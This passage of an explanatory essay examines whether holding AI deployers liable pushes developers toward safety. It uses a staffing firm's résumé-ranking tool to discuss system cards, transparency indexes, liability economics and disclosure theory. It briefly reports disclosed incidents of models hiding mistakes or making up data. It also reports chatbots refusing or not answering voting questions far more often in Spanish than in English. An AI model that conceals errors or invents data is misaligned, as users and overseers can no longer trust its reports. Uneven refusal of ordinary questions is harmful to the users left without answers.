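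The card is less clear about how the purchased version behaves. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without the safeguards it adds in production, though it tested protections for under-18s with those protections in place. OpenAI says production systems also include classifiers, programs that screen requests and replies. A customer can conclude that the finished product is probably safer than the main scores suggest, but not by how much.

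The change log records that on 22 September OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI also warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, which confirms that models change under the same name. When it updated two smaller models in October, it published a separate card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). These disclosures help a customer that checks the website regularly.

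Some of what the firm needs to know is in other documents. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes employment decisions without human review. A firm that read only the system card could miss this condition of safe use. OpenAI also reports some incidents separately. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) says that in September 2026 the company disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such cases in future. Six cases are few for models with so many uses, but a recruiter who relies on a model's summary of a résumé would want to know that models sometimes invent data.

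Anthropic's documents show that a developer can be more specific about safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. The product page for the newer *Claude Fable 5.2* states that the system automatically sends many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and that using Fable models requires 30-day data retention for safety monitoring. A staffing firm would have to consider this retention requirement before sending applicants' personal details through a Fable model.

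The launch of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, shows why this kind of disclosure matters. Its original card described a safeguard that made the model less effective at helping people build competing frontier models. A commenter on Hacker News' *System Card* thread quoted Anthropic's statement that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user". A customer that got poor answers could not have told from its own tests whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard was limiting it. Two days after release, a changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 announced that the safeguard would instead pass such requests to an Opus model, another Claude model. The staffing firm would not have noticed either version, because it does not build AI models. A customer that did could have learned of both from the card, but only by reading it before and after the change.

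### Late and missing cards

A card is most useful before a customer builds on the model, but developers have not always published one in time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. It first offered the model only through the API, so the people without a card were the businesses building products on it. Whether a model is at the frontier matters for catastrophic risk, but a model far behind the frontier can still rank résumés badly.

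OpenAI released its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its own products and the API on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) the same day. The card's early chapters cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and the model's ability to improve AI. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the card, skips much of it on the grounds that the material has to be there in case something goes wrong but looks as one would expect.

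### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the major developers publish. Its researchers give each company one point for each of 100 yes-or-no items it satisfies. The items cover what went into the model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Companies earn points for disclosure rather than safety, so one that published a very high error rate could score higher than one that published nothing.

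In the 2023 first edition, 35 of the items concerned distribution and use. Several closely match the staffing firm's list: whether the developer keeps a change log, explains how it numbers versions, gives notice before retiring a model, and provides guidance on responsible use to firms that build on its models.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives developers an average score of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Some of the fall since 2024 comes from the researchers adding harder items and rating Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so it doesn't show that the average developer now publishes a third less.

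The breakdown of the scores shows that companies often publish results for their models' capabilities and risks, but tend to say too little about their methods for others to reproduce the tests. They disclose especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects this has, which is where the staffing firm would look for incidents at other customers.

The index includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, and all five ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, pressure from business customers has not been enough to change that. This is only indirect evidence against the demand hypothesis, though, because the index counts public disclosures and a large customer may get its answers privately.

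Some evidence suggests that documentation attracts users to open-weight models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, examined about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most often and the limitations and evaluation sections much less often. When the researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, weekly downloads tended to rise. This slightly supports the demand hypothesis, but a download is free and does not show that anyone relied on the card.

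### Incidents in company filings

Public companies' securities filings might be another source of information about incidents at other customers. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents and sorted both incidents and filings into 24 types of risk. For each incident, they checked whether a company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next filing.

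In 950 cases (50%), the companies didn't disclose the type of risk either before or after the incident. In 845 (44.5%) they disclosed it both times, and in 99 (5.2%) only afterwards. The share of incidents whose type of risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For a group of risks that includes discrimination and privacy, it fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since then.

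Even so, the staffing firm would learn little from the filings about what happened elsewhere. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). They revised their risk warnings to mention the product, the harm or some other detail of the incident after just 23 incidents. The sample also leaves out privately held companies such as OpenAI, which Allmendinger and colleagues note is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

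Companies that had only provided the AI system had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 58% of incidents, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed it. If legal exposure alone drove disclosure, one might expect deployers to disclose more. But a few firms strongly affect these figures. Tesla, which warned investors about its driver-assistance features, had disclosed the type of risk before 93% of its incidents, and the private drivers of its cars do not count as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can omit risks particular to AI, including changes that providers make without telling deployers.

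Rao and colleagues (cited by Allmendinger and colleagues) compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation.

### Election questions and the API

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on questions that voters ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) is the first-hand account of the test. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

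When asked the same voting questions in both languages, the services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English. An average over all users would hide this gap, just as it would hide one between groups of job applicants.

NPR covered the findings in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman responded that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers through both the API and the website and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, includes both statements.

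Suppose a local newspaper had built a voter guide on Claude's API. It would have been answerable to its readers for a wrong deadline, so it had a reason to ask about the safeguards before the election. If Aciman was right about them, the newspaper needed to know which ones were missing so that it could build its own. It also needed to know if the safeguards did little for accuracy, as they would if the nonprofit was right that their absence made no difference.

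Anthropic's published election tests would not have settled the matter. They use 600 prompts, half of them harmful, such as requests to write election misinformation, and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The tests measure whether the model follows Anthropic's usage policy, not whether it gets a registration deadline right, so a model could score near 100% and still make many factual errors. The figures in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) on how people use Claude for politics come from its consumer app. Aciman also said that Anthropic had recently improved the app's default instructions for requests for voting advice. Those instructions apply only to the app, so an API customer has to write its own.

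The difference between app and API was already known. In early 2024, Anthropic told reporters that its election safeguards would reach its chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta's spokesman referred businesses using the company's models to a guide on responsible use but was not sure whether the guide mentioned elections. Later that year, AlgorithmWatch tested models on German state elections and found that 45% to 60% of Google Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate. In a browser, Gemini blocked nearly all such questions.

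The staffing firm could make the same mistake with its own tool. A manager might ask the developer's public chatbot to rank applicants by age, see it refuse, and assume that the ranking tool will refuse too.

### What the deployer's own tests can find

A firm that gets no answers can run tests, which works well for common problems. Suppose the tool shortlists 50% of one group and 45% of an equally qualified group. With about 1,560 résumés from each group, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

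Rare failures are much harder to find. A failure that affects one résumé in 1,000 would occur about ten times a year at a firm that processes 10,000 applications annually. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent trials is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at 2,995 trials. A firm that stopped after 500 would have only a 39% chance of seeing it. If the firm saw no failures in 2,995 trials, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, but it could not rule the failure out.

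Running 2,995 résumés of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each through GPT-6.2 Astra, with replies of 200 tokens, would cost about $48 at the prices Rojas reports of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Most of the expense comes from deciding which answers are wrong. If a recruiter needs five minutes for each résumé, the review takes about 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. The trials also have to be independent, so submitting the same 30 résumés 100 times under different names would not work.

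A deployer has to restart its testing after an update, because a clean result for the old version does not show how the new one behaves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it published the card for GPT-6 Astra. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September and described an update to both on 7 October, 15 days later. A recruiter who had started testing either model on 22 September would still have been testing it on 7 October.

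Testing a new version can take less work than the first round if the firm keeps its résumés and the recruiter's judgments, because it can run the same résumés again and review only the answers that differ. But the firm has to know that there is a new version, and the same résumés will miss any new kind of failure that none of them triggers.

Testing separately is also wasteful. If each of the 100 customers in the running example ran the full test, they would spend about 25,000 hours in total. If each ran 30 trials and the integrator combined the results, they would have 3,000 trials for about 250 hours of work, as long as they all used the same version with similar settings. No customer can organise this alone, because it does not know who the others are.

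### What the deployer knows better

Developers can fairly reply that the deployer knows its circumstances better than they do. OpenAI does not know which jobs the staffing firm fills, who applies for them, or whether its recruiters follow the ranking blindly. An error rate measured on engineers' résumés in California may be useless to a firm hiring care workers in Leeds. Publishing it could do harm if the firm relied on it instead of running its own tests.

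The election studies support this reply, because error rates change with the questions and with the definition of an error. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research group Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found problems in 29% of answers to its general English questions, about twice the rate in the nonprofit's test. But 16% of all answers were merely incomplete or unclear, and only 12% were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to the nonprofit's 13.9%. A developer that published a single accuracy figure for elections would have to choose one definition, and a customer could easily misread the result.

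The reply is strong for error rates on the customer's task and for some conditions of safe use, but it doesn't apply to the other items on the firm's list. Knowing its applicants well won't help the firm find out which safeguards the API leaves out, when the model changed, what failures the developer has already found, or what went wrong at 99 other customers. The developer can supply these facts without knowing anything about hiring in Leeds.

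The integrator can measure error rates on résumés better than either of them, because it knows that its product ranks applicants and can test one version for all its customers. Few sellers of finished AI products seem to publish such test results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, found that 25 disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

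## Whether liability on the deployer makes the developer invest in safety

A staffing firm that finds a flaw in its ranking tool can work around it, but often only the developer can remove the flaw from the model. Deployer liability therefore improves the model only if the deployer's losses give the developer a reason to spend money on fixing it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly using factories, cars and guns as examples, and more recently AI.

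### Placing the loss where prevention is cheapest

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. One way is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party will then weigh the harm against the cost of preventing it. If a developer can remove a bias from its model for $1,000,000, and 100 staffing firms would each have to spend $30,000 to work around it, the developer should bear the loss. If the bias comes from a recruiter's instruction to leave out older applicants, the staffing firm should bear the loss, because it can prevent the bias with an hour of training.

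Often both the developer and the staffing firm can take care, and the indifference hypothesis then applies to whichever does not pay for the harm. To remedy this, economists have mainly proposed either splitting the loss between the two or holding one to a standard of care and leaving the rest of the loss with the other. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys the theory that grew out of this work.

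### The claim that placement does not matter

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain without cost, they will reach the efficient outcome whichever of them the law makes responsible. The developer and the 100 staffing firms would then take the same precautions whoever bears the losses. If the firms bear them, they will pay the developer for any improvement that saves them more than it costs. If the developer bears them, it will make the same improvements unprompted, raise its fees to cover the losses that remain, and offer a discount to firms that review rejections.

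The argument holds only if buyers know how safe the product is, the parties can agree on a deal and enforce it cheaply, and whoever is liable can pay.

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, proved a version of the claim for products such as guns and lawnmowers, whose users may injure someone else. A staffing firm whose tool harms an applicant is in the same position as those users. In the model, manufacturers compete, buyers can see how safe a product is, and users can pay for the harm they cause. Under these conditions, making only the user liable produces the best result. Users take proper care, demand the right safety features and buy the right amount, so the manufacturer invests in safety even though nobody can sue it.

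This is the simplest version of the demand hypothesis. It depends on buyers being able to assess the models they buy, and system cards omit most of the facts the staffing firm needs to do that.

### A $1,000,000 improvement

In the earlier example, each of the 100 staffing firms has a 4% chance per year of losing $1,000,000. Suppose the developer can halve that risk for all of them by spending $1,000,000 once on better training, and that a new model replaces this one after a year. Each firm's expected loss falls from $40,000 to $20,000, so together they save 100 × $20,000 = $2,000,000, which makes the improvement worth its $1,000,000 cost.

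If the firms bear the losses and can see the improvement, they will pay more for the better model. Let *f* be the share of the $2,000,000 saving that the developer can collect in higher fees. The improvement costs $1,000,000, so the developer gains *f* × $2,000,000 − $1,000,000, which is positive only if *f* is more than one half. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and split the saving evenly, the developer only breaks even.

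If the firms cannot see the improvement, they will pay the same fee with or without it, and the developer would lose $1,000,000. The firms would learn about the improvement only slowly from experience. Even someone who could see the records of all 100 firms would learn little from one good year, because the unimproved model would produce two or fewer losses in about 23% of years, assuming that the losses are independent.

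The firms could also split the cost of the training, at $10,000 each. But the developer would improve the model for everyone, so each firm would rather let the other 99 pay. Ordinary API pricing doesn't raise that much either. At the prices quoted earlier for GPT-6.2 Astra, a firm that ranks 10,000 résumés a year pays about $160 for the model. The integrator could make the deal more easily, because it can negotiate once and spread the cost over all its customers.

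Now suppose the developer bears all the losses. It invests regardless of what customers can see, because spending $1,000,000 avoids $2,000,000 of liability. Each firm could also prevent $10,000 of expected loss by paying a recruiter $5,000 a year to review rejections, but it would save nothing by doing so because the developer bears the losses. The table totals the yearly costs for the whole group, assuming that review prevents the same $10,000 per firm with either version of the model.

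| Precautions taken | Arises when | Remaining losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody is liable | $4,000,000 | $0 | $4,000,000 |
| Review only | Firms are liable and cannot see the improvement | $3,000,000 | $500,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Improvement only | Developer is liable | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Both | Firms are liable, see the improvement and pay enough for it | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 |

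If the improvement stays invisible, no split of the losses gets the developer to invest and the firms to review, because each side acts only when it bears more than half of each loss. With other numbers a split could work, but there is no general reason to expect that one will.

A standard of care can do better by making the developer pay only if it failed to make the improvement, and the firms pay otherwise. The developer then invests to escape liability, and the firms review because they bear the remaining losses. But a court would have to know that the improvement was available and worth its cost, and the developer has most of the evidence. The developer could also require review by contract, as OpenAI's usage policies do for high-stakes hiring decisions, but it can't easily tell whether a recruiter has read the résumé or just clicked "confirm".

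### Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain

The example takes the developer's share of the saving as given. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives it from a model with one developer and several competing firms that use its model. They move in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the developer over its access fee.
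3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Everyone knows what happened at the earlier stages, so the firms see the developer's investment before they agree to a fee. The basic version represents deployer liability with informed buyers, because only the firms bear the losses from accidents, as penalties or damage to their reputation.

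Tsoy measures safety work by the amount of training data devoted to it. If the developer supplies *n* and a firm adds *k*, the firm's effective amount is *k* + *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general safety data is only partly useful for specific tasks such as ranking résumés or booking flights. The firm's cost per unit of output is then *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β. Safety work reduces the fraction, with diminishing returns, but does not affect *a*.

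Each firm adds data until another item would cost more than it saves. If that happens at 100 items, a firm adds 40 when the developer's work counts for 60, and 70 when it counts for only 30. The developer profits from doing more because a firm with less data to add can afford a higher fee.

The developer may still invest too little in safety, because it pays the whole cost of its work and collects only part of the benefit. Under a flat subscription fee, and as long as the firms still add some work of their own, its investment is φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, where φ is the developer's bargaining power. If φ and ρ are both one half, the developer invests (1/2)² = 1/4 of that level. The firms would gain as a group by paying for more, but they bargain one at a time, after the developer has already spent the money.

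In the model, fierce competition can offset the developer's weak incentive to invest in safety, so underinvestment isn't certain. Competition makes each firm value safety more than the industry as a whole does, because a firm with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals.

In Tsoy's model, rival developers and open-weight models lower the fee by giving each firm a better alternative, but they don't change the incumbent developer's investment in safety. This counts somewhat against the demand hypothesis, which relies partly on firms' threat to switch. A firm that switches to an open-weight model generally gets less safety work in total, because it has only its own work and the model's baseline safety.

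If legislators only move part of the existing liability from the firms to the developer, the developer raises its fees, but investment and profits stay the same. In the running example, a developer that took over half of each firm's $40,000 liability would charge each firm $20,000 more. This is Coase's claim again, and it holds because everyone in the model is informed and can pay.

When legislators add liability, they affect investment in safety in two opposing ways. Larger penalties for avoidable accidents make safety work more valuable. But penalties that safety work cannot reduce make the business less profitable and shrink the sales over which the work pays off. In Tsoy's equations, investment depends on the product of the market's profitability and the avoidable cost. Suppose these start at 0.80 and 0.010, which gives 0.0080. If new liability lowers profitability to 0.75 and raises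 the avoidable cost to 0.012, the product rises to 0.0090, so investment rises. If profitability falls to 0.75 but the avoidable cost rises only to 0.0105, the product falls to about 0.0079, so investment falls.

### When a weak standard backfires

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never reduces investment, provided it is not so strict that firms give up the model or the developer leaves the market. By contrast, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that weak standards can reduce investment when they apply only downstream.

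In Laufer and colleagues' simplest game, a developer raises a product's safety from zero, and a specialist that adapts the model then raises it further. Each pays the square of the safety it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and the two agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. In the original game they bargain over the split, but an equal split shows the mechanism most simply.

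Without regulation, each side adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, the developer can invest nothing, because the specialist will have to supply all of it. That costs the specialist 0.49² = 0.2401 out of revenue of 0.245, which leaves it a profit of 0.0049, just enough to stay in business. The developer keeps its full 0.245. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.49. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, so a badly chosen one could reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that every split that gives both sides a share of the revenue has some minimum that lowers safety.

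Setting standards for both sides avoids the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each side earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. A promise between them would not have achieved this, because the specialist moves last and would profit by stopping short of 1.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has a reason to invest in safety because the specialist doesn't make up for its cutbacks. The specialist adds the same 0.25 to safety wherever the developer stops, because each further step costs the specialist more than the one before. A developer that cuts back therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. A minimum standard removes this reason to invest, because the specialist then has to make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, firms can buy safety data at a constant price and make up the shortfall even without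 a standard, so a standard below their chosen level changes nothing.

The developer's incentive to invest also depends on whether it bargains before or after investing. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much work to leave to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, it bargains after investing, so leaving more work to the firms lowers the fee they will pay.

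A staffing firm fits neither paper's model neatly. Its first few precautions are cheap, and later ones are expensive or impossible without access to the AI model's internals, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues. But when its contract comes up for renewal, the firm can pay less for a worse AI model, as in Tsoy's version. In both papers, regulators also enforce standards perfectly, whereas lawsuits are less predictable. Still, a negligence rule that binds only deployers resembles a minimum standard for downstream firms, since a deployer that meets the standard escapes liability. If courts asked little of deployers and nothing of developers, the backfiring result would be a real concern.

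### Human supervision and hidden accuracy

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) consider it unrealistic to assume that customers can see the developer's investment, and their University of Barcelona working paper, *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, drops that assumption.

The user, who might be an engineer with an AI-generated bridge design, chooses between a safe course and a risky one that could injure other people. The AI system is reliable with probability *p*; otherwise its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. A system with *p* = 0.8 is therefore right 90% of the time. The developer can pay to raise *p*, but the user sees only the general state of the technology. The user can also pay to check the recommendation, which sometimes exposes an unreliable one.

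If the user is liable and cannot see *p*, the user checks as much as is worthwhile for society, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy. Charging more would not solve this, because a high price does not prove that the system is accurate. If the user can see *p*, the same liability rule leads both the developer to invest and the user to check the right amount. Visibility alone accounts for the difference, as in the running example, and this explains why Tsoy's developer invests without being liable. The theory of voluntary disclosure addresses whether a developer would choose to make its investment visible.

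If the developer is liable, it invests in safety, but the user's behaviour gets worse. Users usually check too little and take too much risk. Sometimes they are too cautious instead. For example, an engineer who knows they won't bother to check, and who fears for their reputation, may avoid the tool altogether.

Good supervision by the user can also weaken the developer's incentive to make the system accurate. If the user's checks catch 80% of unreliable recommendations, the developer avoids only a fifth as much liability by improving accuracy as it would without them. De Chiara and colleagues show that better checking can therefore lead to a system that is less accurate than is efficient.

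They conclude that the best rule may change over time. Making the user liable can be better only while review is worth its cost. Once the technology is good enough to make review unnecessary, making the developer liable is better, because only developer liability encourages further improvement. In the running example, a better model might reduce the losses that review prevents from $10,000 per firm to less than $5,000. Review would then no longer be worth paying for, and deployer liability would lose its main advantage.

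De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule that makes the developer liable only if the user has checked the output. This rule often combines the benefits of the other two, but it can lead users to do wasteful checks just to shift the liability. It also requires proof that the user checked and, in some cases, proof of what the check found. A staffing firm would therefore have to keep a record of each review.

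### What happened to medical implants

These models predict that a liable developer will invest in safety or raise its fees. A supplier can also stop selling, as American plastics companies did in the early 1990s. Galasso and Luo (2019) studied the consequences in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*

Vitek, the leading US maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt in June 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. DuPont, which had supplied the polymer, then faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from this use. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

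DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the suppliers that stayed demanded that buyers promise to cover their legal losses and prove they could do so.

To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo counted US patent applications from 1985 to 1995 that led to a patent, in 2,696 narrow categories of medical device. They compared implant categories, where at least 80% of patents concerned implants, with the other categories before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two products at the centre of the lawsuits, to see the effect on makers of other devices, such as heart valves and artificial hips. The two groups had followed similar trends until 1990. Afterwards,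 implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the comparison, a fall of 36%.

Implant patenting might also have fallen because patients lost confidence in implants, or because implant makers feared lawsuits against themselves. To test these explanations, Galasso and Luo compared US firms with foreign ones, which faced the same American patients and courts but could buy materials more easily from suppliers outside the United States. Patenting fell significantly more among US firms, which suggests that the loss of materials was a cause. The suppliers' own patenting on polymers did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability unless they helped design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later.

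Galasso and Luo mention AI as a natural setting for the same problem, since it also has large suppliers of general-purpose inputs and many small customers that might go bankrupt. The running example is similar, because the developer would earn about $160 a year from a staffing firm but take on an expected loss of $40,000. A developer that became liable for hiring decisions might well prohibit hiring uses instead of spending $1,000,000 to make them safer.

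It would not have to, because the firms already bear that $40,000 under deployer liability. If it made the improvement, the developer could cover its costs by charging each firm about $30,000 more: $10,000 for the training and $20,000 for the remaining losses. The firms would be better off paying that than bearing the $40,000. But the developer would have to charge more for résumés than for birthday poems, and a general-purpose API has one price per token. Hay and Spier show that a single price is risky when a manufacturer cannot tell its safe customers from its harmful ones. The price has to cover the average harm, and if the safe customers are more sensitive to price, they leave first. DuPont had a similar pricing problem, since implant makers could have bought its polymers from its other customers.

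The comparison is weaker in other respects. DuPont sold a sound material and knew little about implants, whereas an AI developer trains the model and can often reduce its flaws. Implants were also a negligible market for the polymer industry, while business customers are important to AI developers. A developer might therefore abandon a risky use, but it is unlikely to abandon business customers altogether. Galasso and Luo also measured patents, and a fall in patents does not show whether patients were safer.

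Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), may be the better guide to lawsuits over a developer's own mistakes. It followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020 and looked at lawsuits against the device makers themselves. During the litigation, a sued company was about 40% less likely to seek approval for new products in the affected category. The decline did not spread to other categories, and it ended soon after the litigation did. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. Liability seems to have worked much better when it fell on the company that designed the product.

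### Deployers that cannot pay

The discussion so far has assumed that the liable party can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when they cannot. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since that is all they can lose. They will therefore take too little care, and they may take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

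Suppose each staffing firm has only $300,000. Its expected loss falls to 0.04 × $300,000 = $12,000 a year, although its applicants' expected losses are still $40,000. Review cuts the chance of a loss from 4% to 3%, which saves the firm $3,000, so it will not spend $5,000 on review. Halving the risk saves each firm $6,000, or $600,000 across all 100. The developer would not spend $1,000,000 to do that, even if the firms could see the improvement and paid the developer everything they saved. With these numbers, the firms will not pay for review and the developer will not halve the risk whenever each firm has less than $500,000.

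Insurance only partly solves this problem. A firm with $300,000 in assets has little reason to buy $1,000,000 of cover, because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never bear. Insured firms may also take less care if the insurer cannot check what they do. Shavell (2005) considers compulsory insurance and a minimum level of assets for anyone who carries on the activity. An asset minimum would keep out small firms, including careful ones.

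Hay and Spier propose that the user pay as much as it can and the manufacturer pay the rest. In the example, each firm would pay $300,000 of a claim and the developer $700,000. The developer's expected liability would be 100 × 0.04 × $700,000 = $2,800,000 a year. Halving the risk would save the developer $1,400,000, so it would make the improvement even if no customer could see it. The firms would still not pay for review, but the applicants would be fully compensated. The AI LEAD Act would reverse the order, making the deployer liable when the developer cannot pay.

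Moving a loss to the developer helps because the developer is usually richer, but some harms would bankrupt it too. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks for simplicity, and no liability rule handles them well. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and its developer has $50 billion. The expected harm is $500 million, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million. A $40 million precaution that halves the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would not take it.

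Negligence works better than strict liability here, for a reason Shavell identified. A developer that takes the precaution meets the standard of care and escapes liability entirely, so it spends $40 million to avoid paying $50 million. This counts against the Future of Life Institute's proposal of strict liability for catastrophic harm, at least where a court could tell which precautions were reasonable. But if the precaution cost $60 million, the developer wouldn't take it under either rule, and a regulator would have to require it before the model was released.

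## Why developers do not volunteer everything to buyers who bear the risk

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, deployer liability leads the developer to invest in accuracy only if customers can see the result. A developer whose model is safer should therefore want to show customers that it is. An old argument in economics is that nearly every seller in this position will reveal what it knows, even if no law requires it.

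### The unravelling argument

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. A seller knows how good its product is and can either prove it or say nothing. It cannot lie successfully because buyers can check its claims. Buyers know that the seller has the information, so they take silence as bad news. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to avoid being mistaken for an average seller. Silence then looks worse, which gives the next-best seller a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst product stays silent.

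Suppose a developer's model is equally likely to be one of three kinds, and the staffing firm cannot tell which. The firm's expected loss from discrimination claims is $10,000 a year with the first kind, $40,000 with the second and $60,000 with the third. If no developer disclosed anything, the firm would expect to lose ($10,000 + $40,000 + $60,000) / 3, or about $36,667 a year, and would base what it pays for the model on that figure.

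A developer with the $10,000 model can make its product worth $26,667 more to the firm by proving which model it has. Once such developers disclose, the firm can infer that a silent developer has one of the other two models, with an average loss of ($40,000 + $60,000) / 2 = $50,000. A developer with the $40,000 model then gains $10,000 by disclosing. Only a developer with the $60,000 model gains nothing by disclosing, so the firm knows that any developer who stays silent has that model.

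Deployer liability should strengthen this process, because the firm cares about these differences only as far as it bears the losses. If the developer had promised to reimburse every claim, the firm would pay the same for all three models and disclosure would earn the developer nothing. A good developer therefore gains more from informing customers when they bear more of the loss, which is the theoretical basis for the demand hypothesis.

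### What a $15,000 cost changes

Disclosure is rarely free, because the developer may have to run a test for hiring, pay lawyers to review the results and answer customers' questions about them. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that such costs can stop unravelling partway down. The table adds a cost of $15,000 per customer to the example.

| Expected loss with the model | Loss the firm assumes if the developer is silent | Gain from disclosing | Discloses if it is free? | Discloses at $15,000? |
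|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $36,667 | $26,667 | Yes | Yes |
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $0 | No | No |

The developer with the $40,000 model now stays silent too, because disclosing would cost $15,000 and gain it only $10,000. The firm can no longer tell that developer's model from one that is 50% riskier.

This outcome depends partly on what the firm already believes. If the firm assumed that every silent developer had the $60,000 model, a developer with the $40,000 model would gain $20,000 by correcting that assumption, so it would pay the $15,000. Both outcomes are stable because the firm's assumption is correct in each. A developer with the $40,000 model always reveals it if the cost is below $10,000 and never does if the cost is above $20,000. Between those amounts, the result depends on how suspicious customers are.

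The cost of disclosing also matters more when the firm bears less of the loss. If the firm bore only half the loss, a developer with the $10,000 model would gain just $13,333 by being the first to disclose, so even the developer of the best model might not disclose. If the firm had only $300,000 to lose on a $1,000,000 claim, the gain would fall to $8,000.

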